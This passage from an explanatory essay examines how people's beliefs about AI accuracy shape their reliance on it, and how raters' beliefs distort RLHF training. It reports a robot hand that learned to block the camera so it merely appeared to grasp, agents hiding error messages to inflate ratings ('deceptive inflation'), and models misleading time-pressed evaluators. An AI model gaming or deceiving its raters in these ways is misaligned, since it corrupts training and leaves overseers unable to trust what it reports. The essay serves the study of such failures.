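People who weren't told the AI's accuracy switched to its answers about equally often for all three versions. They typically expected it to be right 60% of the time, which was true only of the best version. Telling people the accuracy made them switch less often to the two worse versions' answers. It had no significant effect for the best version, as would be expected if people had already assumed 60% accuracy.

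Among participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy, those who expected more of it switched more. Belief in the AI similarly predicted delegation in the multi-task experiment. Holding participants' confidence in their own guess constant, each additional correct guess they expected from the AI was associated with about 4 points more switching. Each extra 10 points of confidence in their own guess was associated with about 3 points less. Participants stated these expectations after switching, but the extra groups who answered beforehand expected much the same, so switching probably hadn't inflated the answers much. The effect of disclosure is better evidence that beliefs affect reliance, because the researchers randomly assigned who was told the accuracy.

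Whether people made better decisions is less clear. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* concludes that disclosure protected people from the worst AI, since those who didn't know its accuracy lost 5 points by consulting it and those who knew it lost almost nothing. But both groups finished at 25%. The uninformed group lost more because it started higher, at 30%, which must have been luck, as both groups made their first guesses on the same transcripts before learning anything about the AI. For the 40% version, the informed group finished about 6 points ahead, but this difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after allowing for the groups' different starting points.

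Disclosing the AI's accuracy also failed to correct participants' overconfidence in their own guesses, which was a larger mistake. They were about 60% sure of their guesses on average, but only about 35% were right. Participants who knew that the AI was 60% accurate got 46% right, when they could have got 60% by adopting all its guesses. They had not been told their own accuracy, and if they believed it was also 60%, the rule would have given them no reason to switch.

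The participants learned how many of these same five guesses were right. Most users will never get such a precise figure. The accuracy scores they see published usually come from other people's questions.

### Radiologists and shared information

Professionals also struggle to combine an AI's judgement with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, sometimes with access to the AI's estimate and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. Measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, the AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

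Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%.

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist's final estimate $P$ depended on the two sources of information:

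$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times (\text{log-odds from own reading})$$

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who follows Bayes' rule with correct beliefs gives both the AI's evidence and their own a weight of 1 ($b = d = 1$). The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI a weight of 0.26, which is much too low.

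In the best-fitting model, radiologists underweighted the AI's prediction and also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a person who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction.

Suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, considers the patient's history, and puts the chance at 20%. The AI's estimate is 40%. This looks like evidence for the abnormality because it is above the usual 10%, and if it were independent of what the radiologist knew, it would multiply the odds by six. Even with the low weight that radiologists gave the AI, the radiologist's estimate would rise from 20% to 32%. But if the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow, the radiologist had already taken that evidence into account and should have stayed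 at 20%. The radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was in this middle range, where Bayes' rule would have lowered them on average.

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI. If their idea was mistaken, they underestimated how informative the AI was and wrongly expected its errors to be unrelated to their own. Asking them how accurate they thought the AI was would reveal only the first mistake.

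### Two ways to lose from advice

Many studies judge reliance by results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the traditional view counts accepting a wrong recommendation as over-reliance and rejecting a right one as under-reliance. This treats good decisions as mistakes when they turn out badly. If you are 70% sure of your answer and the machine is 80% accurate, you should follow it when you disagree, but it will be wrong in 37% of those cases, and your choice will then count as over-reliance. The traditional view also counts people as over-relying if they had already reached the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them.

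Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on hindsight in this way. They define a person's reliance level as how often the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then calculate the best expected result given the available information, and the best expected result for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does. The gap between the two is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second result and the person's actual performance is the discrimination loss, caused by following the AI on the wrong occasions.

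Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Half are about grammar, where the AI is right 80% of the time, and half are about travel, where it is right 40% of the time.

| What the person does | Right answers | Best possible when following the AI this often | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on grammar only | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it on grammar and half of travel | 65 | 65 | 5 | 0 |
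| Always follows it | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Follows it on a random half of all questions | 50 | 70 | 0 | 20 |

(Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that a person could gain from choosing well, which here is 10 answers, the difference between 70 and the 60 that come from always following the AI.)

The person who follows the AI at random relies on it exactly as often as they should but gets the fewest answers right. A prior with the wrong level tends to produce reliance loss, and one with the wrong error profile tends to produce discrimination loss. A researcher who measures only how often people take advice will miss discrimination loss.

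Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance only a little, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

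The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because the main analysis compares people with an ideal decision-maker who can effectively see how each case turned out, so it counts some bad luck as poor judgement. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together.

### Correcting expectations

The simplest correction is to tell people how accurate the AI is. In another of the reanalysed experiments, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Those who saw the AI's accuracy alongside its verdict did better than those who saw a heatmap explaining the verdict. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group shown the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

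This is puzzling, because a single accuracy figure can't show which of the AI's verdicts are wrong. The rule for combining judgements suggests that people who know the AI is, say, 85% accurate choose better occasions to overrule it, because they can limit this to cases where they are more than 85% sure themselves. Even so, every group would have done better by always following the AI, which consistently outperformed people at this task.

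Better beliefs don't always lead to better decisions. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people saw an AI's assessment of whether a defendant would be re-arrested. They estimated the probability of re-arrest better than people without the AI did, but their yes-or-no predictions were only about as good.

Training before use can tell people more about an AI than a single accuracy figure. Agarwal and colleagues told radiologists how accurate their AI was on various conditions and how it compared with other radiologists, then showed them 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. The radiologists also had to pass a comprehension test. At the end of the experiment, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. They also knew that its predictions were based only on the X-ray, which they needed to know to avoid counting the same evidence twice. They still underweighted the predictions and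 double-counted the evidence. The training wasn't enough to prevent these errors, but because everyone received it, the experiment can't show whether it helped. Extra pay for accuracy made no significant difference, so the errors probably weren't due to a lack of effort.

Examples may work better when they show people where a machine fails, as feedback on Marvin's errors did in the assembly-line game. Explaining why an aid might err, as in the search for camouflaged soldiers, can make people more forgiving of its errors, but this helps only if the aid is accurate enough to rely on. Changing how a machine looks, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with their neutral presentation, is less targeted, and the evidence that it improves decisions is weaker.

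Correcting people's beliefs about themselves may be just as useful. With the AI's help, 48% of the radiologists improved. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. They also cite an earlier analysis in which experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would gain. The link between realistic self-assessment and gains is only a correlation, but it fits the lie-detection results, in which people knew how good the AI was and overestimated themselves. A training session could test people without the AI and show them their scores next to the AI's.

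Taking away people's choice of when to rely on the AI may sometimes be easier. Researchers such as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) have built algorithms that predict which cases people will handle better than the machine and assign each case accordingly. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would suit the radiologists they studied, with the AI deciding some cases alone and radiologists deciding most of the rest without seeing its prediction. For one common abnormality, the most accurate division of labour would lead to fewer serious errors than radiologists working alone and save about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement, it would be best to show them the prediction far more often.

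A hospital can divide its X-rays this way because it has thousands of similar cases and specialists who can check them. People who use a chatbot for whatever comes up have to decide for themselves which answers to trust.

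## Using evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback

People's mistaken beliefs about an AI can also shape how it behaves, because companies train their models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a system's behaviour or choose the better of two attempts, and the system learns to behave in ways they rate highly. If a rater wrongly believes that the system succeeded, training reinforces the behaviour that failed.

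This happened with a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it learned to block the camera's view of an object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the illusion and knew how to correct it. Someone rating a long computer program may have no such aid.

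Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the rater believes the machine did and treating the rating as feedback on that believed behavior. If a rater praises a clip of a robot hand because they think it grasped the ball, the system should learn that grasping is good, even if the hand never grasped it.

### Trusting and sceptical raters

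Raters' assumptions matter most for things they can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI agent installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a rater gives −5 to a visible failure, −6 to a hidden one and 0 to no attempt. If the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a log with no errors hides a failure, they will give it −3. Hiding the error therefore raises the agent's score from −5 to −3, and it helps the agent unless the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log hides a failure.

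Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the rater finds tedious. A rater who assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation will teach it to turn on the logging anyway. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, training that prefers some worse behaviour to the best one must produce at least one of these problems.

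Lang and colleagues then tried correcting for the beliefs of simulated raters. Ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour in any of four test cases, while the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case didn't contain enough information to determine what the rater wanted.

### Ratings as sums of believed features

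The 2024 model represents a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which is far more than anyone keeps in mind. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If $b_i$ is how strongly a rater believes feature $i$ is present, and $v_i$ is how much the rater values that feature, the rating is

$$\sum_i b_i\, v_i$$

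What the behaviour is really worth to the rater depends on the features it actually has, $f_i$:

$$\sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

The plan is to recover the values $v_i$ from the ratings, then train the machine on the second sum instead of the first.

Here is an invented example with two features, grasping the ball and blocking the camera's view:

| Clip | What happened | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
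| First | Grasp, clear view | Grasp, clear view | 10 |
| Second | No grasp, blocked view | Grasp, blocked view | 8 |

The first clip shows that a grasp is worth 10. A system that ignores the rater's beliefs will use the second clip to value blocking the view at 8, since that is all the hand did. A system that accounts for those beliefs will treat the 8 as the combined value of a grasp and a blocked view, and so value blocking the view at −2.

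In training, this mistake can teach the hand to block the camera instead of grasping. If the hand manages a real grasp in only half of its attempts, the first system will give it an average score of 5 for trying in clear view and 8 for just blocking the camera.

Knowing the rater's beliefs is enough to recover the rater's values, but to score new clips correctly, the system must also detect whether the hand really grasped the ball.

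### When the values stay ambiguous

Without the first clip, we would know only that a grasp and a blocked view are together worth 8. The values could be 10 and −2, 4 and 4, or 0 and 8. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It matters only if it affects the score of something the machine could do. If the hand blocked the view whenever it grasped the ball and at no other time, the total would be enough.

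We can work out the value of a behaviour from the ratings if we can build its actual features by adding and subtracting combinations of features that the rater believed they saw. In the example, the rater never knowingly saw a blocked view without a grasp, but subtracting the first believed combination from the second gives one, so its value is 8 − 10 = −2.

Lang and Forré also consider a person who rates computer code and never notices security flaws. We can't tell from the ratings how much this person dislikes such flaws. Someone who liked the flaws but also missed them could give the same ratings, so a system trained on the ratings could learn to add flaws.

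One noticed flaw can resolve this. Suppose the rater gives 3 to a working program that seems secure and −7 to one that seems equally good except for a security flaw. Then the flaw must be worth −10. If the first program also had a security flaw that the rater missed, we can now correct its score from 3 to −7. A false alarm would be just as informative, because the rating depends on what the rater believed. The method can therefore work even if raters miss many flaws, as long as they sometimes think they have found a flaw of each kind.

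Knowing something about people's values in advance can make up for missing ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child, Alice, rates stories that may be scary or contain moral lessons. If we know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, we can work out how much Alice likes scariness without showing her a scary story.

### Covering the rater's list of features

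Researchers rarely know which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré show that a different list of features can be used instead if it covers the rater's, meaning it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the rater's own list allows.

Suppose a rater thinks only about bugs and takes off 2 points for each one. A researcher's list that counts crashes and wrong results separately can reproduce this by taking off 2 points for each crash and each wrong result. A list that counts only crashes does not cover the rater's list, because it can't represent the points lost for wrong results. The researcher's list must also match the rater's beliefs, so if the rater overlooks a wrong result, the model of their beliefs must leave it out too.

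A more detailed list of errors needs more varied ratings. Suppose every program the rater sees has one crash and one wrong result, and the ratings show that the two together lower the score by 4 points. That is enough to work out the value of a bug on the rater's own list, which counts both errors simply as bugs. It is not enough for the researcher's list, which separates them, because the crash could account for all 4 points.

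#### Features from a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. As such a model processes text or images, it produces thousands of internal numbers. Earlier research suggests that weighted sums of these numbers represent many human concepts. The proposal works like this:

1. One version of the model looks at what the rater saw and imitates the rater's understanding of it.
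2. Researchers find the weights that best turn this version's internal numbers into the rater's scores.
3. A fully capable version looks at everything the machine did.
4. Researchers apply the same weights to the second version's internal numbers, and train the machine on the resulting scores.

If this works, a flaw the rater missed will appear only in the second version's numbers, so it will lower the score.

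Lang and Forré consider imitating the rater the most speculative part. It is easiest when the rater lacks information but not skill, because researchers can then use the same model to predict the ratings and show it only what the rater saw. Apart from that restriction, this is ordinary training on human ratings.

When the evaluator lacks skill, Lang and Forré suggest prompting or retraining the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version from earlier in its training. But a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal representations. An earlier version may be less capable than the final one, but its weaknesses may still differ from a person's, since people and models find different tasks hard.

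### The evidence so far

Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal. Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical. They suggest starting with simulated raters whose beliefs are known, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly.

The evidence is better for the problem than for the solution. Lang and Forré cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models misled people with too little time or expertise to judge the models' answers and programs, so the models seemed to perform better than they did.

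The closest experiment on raters' beliefs is in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which studies how beliefs about a machine's abilities can affect what raters want it to do. For example, someone who trusts a robot's balance may prefer that it take a short route along a ledge, while someone who expects it to fall may prefer the long way round. In the human study, priming people changed both their beliefs about the machine's abilities and their preferences. The paper also shows, in theory and in simulations, that wrong beliefs about those abilities can lead to worse behaviour after training. It leaves open whether correcting people's beliefs would improve a system trained entirely on their ratings.

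Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But how small the errors in belief must be depends on the ratings, and people's beliefs about machines are hard to measure precisely.

### What raters would have to report

A low score can mean that a rater thinks a flaw is likely or that they strongly dislike it. To tell which, researchers would have to use the elicitation methods described earlier to ask what the rater believes, for instance "How likely is it that this program has a security flaw?" A general rating of the machine's accuracy wouldn't be enough, because modelling the rater requires a separate belief for each feature. Asking about a sample of the rated items might be enough to build and check the model.

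The rater's prior matters most when they can't check the work. Suppose two raters both value a secure program at 10 and take off 20 for a security flaw. The first expects flaws in 5% of the AI's programs, and the second in 40%. If neither can recognise a flaw, reading a program won't change these beliefs, and they will score it like this:

| | Expects flaws in 5% | Expects flaws in 40% |
|---|---|---|
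| Can't recognise flaws | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Would notice 90% of flaws, and finds none | 9.9 | 8.8 |

In the first row, the raters differ by 7 points on the same program, although they want the same thing. In the second row, they differ by only about 1 point, because finding no flaw has lowered both estimates.

A rater who can't recognise flaws also gives every otherwise similar program the same score, so we can't learn from one such rater's scores how much a flaw matters. In principle, we could learn it from two raters with different priors, if we knew those priors and could assume that the raters shared the same values. For example, if they expect flaws in 5% and 40% of programs and give scores of 9 and 2, we can infer that they value a flawed program 20 points less than a flawless one. But if the second rater really expected flaws in 30% of programs, the difference would be 28 points, so an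 error in measuring priors would make us misjudge what people want.

Evaluators' mistakes also do more harm when they are predictable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to anticipate, any robustly capable system will end up saying what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. Belief models depend on the same predictability, since researchers can correct only mistakes that follow a pattern. The system can still learn any pattern that their model misses.

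### Questions for cognitive science

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wants cognitive scientists to study these mistakes. Under "Systematic human error", *Cognitive Science*, from the institute's research agenda, lists "idiosyncratic priors" first among the reasons human judgements might mislead training, followed by limited attention, biases and flawed reasoning. It assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory establish, but that the model has more information about the task than its raters do.

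The agenda gives eight example research questions. Several are about getting better feedback from raters by giving them more time, letting them discuss their ratings, or letting them question the model. Others are about whether weaker AI assistants could help, or whether people could judge a debate between two copies of the model. None is about measuring raters' priors or modelling what raters believe the AI did.

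Two of the other ideas, pooling several people's ratings and giving more weight to confident ones, would work better for some errors than for others. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But if all three watch the robot hand from the same misleading angle, they may all make the same mistake, and the majority will do no better than one rater. They may also be quite confident that the hand grasped the ball, and weighting by confidence would then make matters worse.

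Another question on the agenda is whether people can judge an expert model by surface features such as its tone. The experiments with exam questions give reason for caution, since longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem*, also from the institute, that AI developers depend on human judgements at every stage of training but know very little about them. They identify five weak points in human supervision: biased judgement that varies with context, disagreement over values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise needed to check the work. Raters' priors matter most for the last of these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that for some tasks in AI safety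 research, "human approval does not indicate correctness".

In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures and how to correct its biases. An experiment on belief models could help answer these questions without an advanced AI. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) recommend studying such questions with people playing the part of the AI.

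For example, experimenters could tell raters to award 10 points for a grasp and take off 2 for a blocked view. They could then show them clips in which a person's hand sometimes only seems to hold a ball. The raters would score each clip and say how likely they thought it was that the hand had grasped the ball. Because the experimenters chose the point values, they could check whether the reported beliefs help recover those values from the scores. They could also test whether the scores are weighted sums of the raters' beliefs, which Lang and Forré assume throughout.
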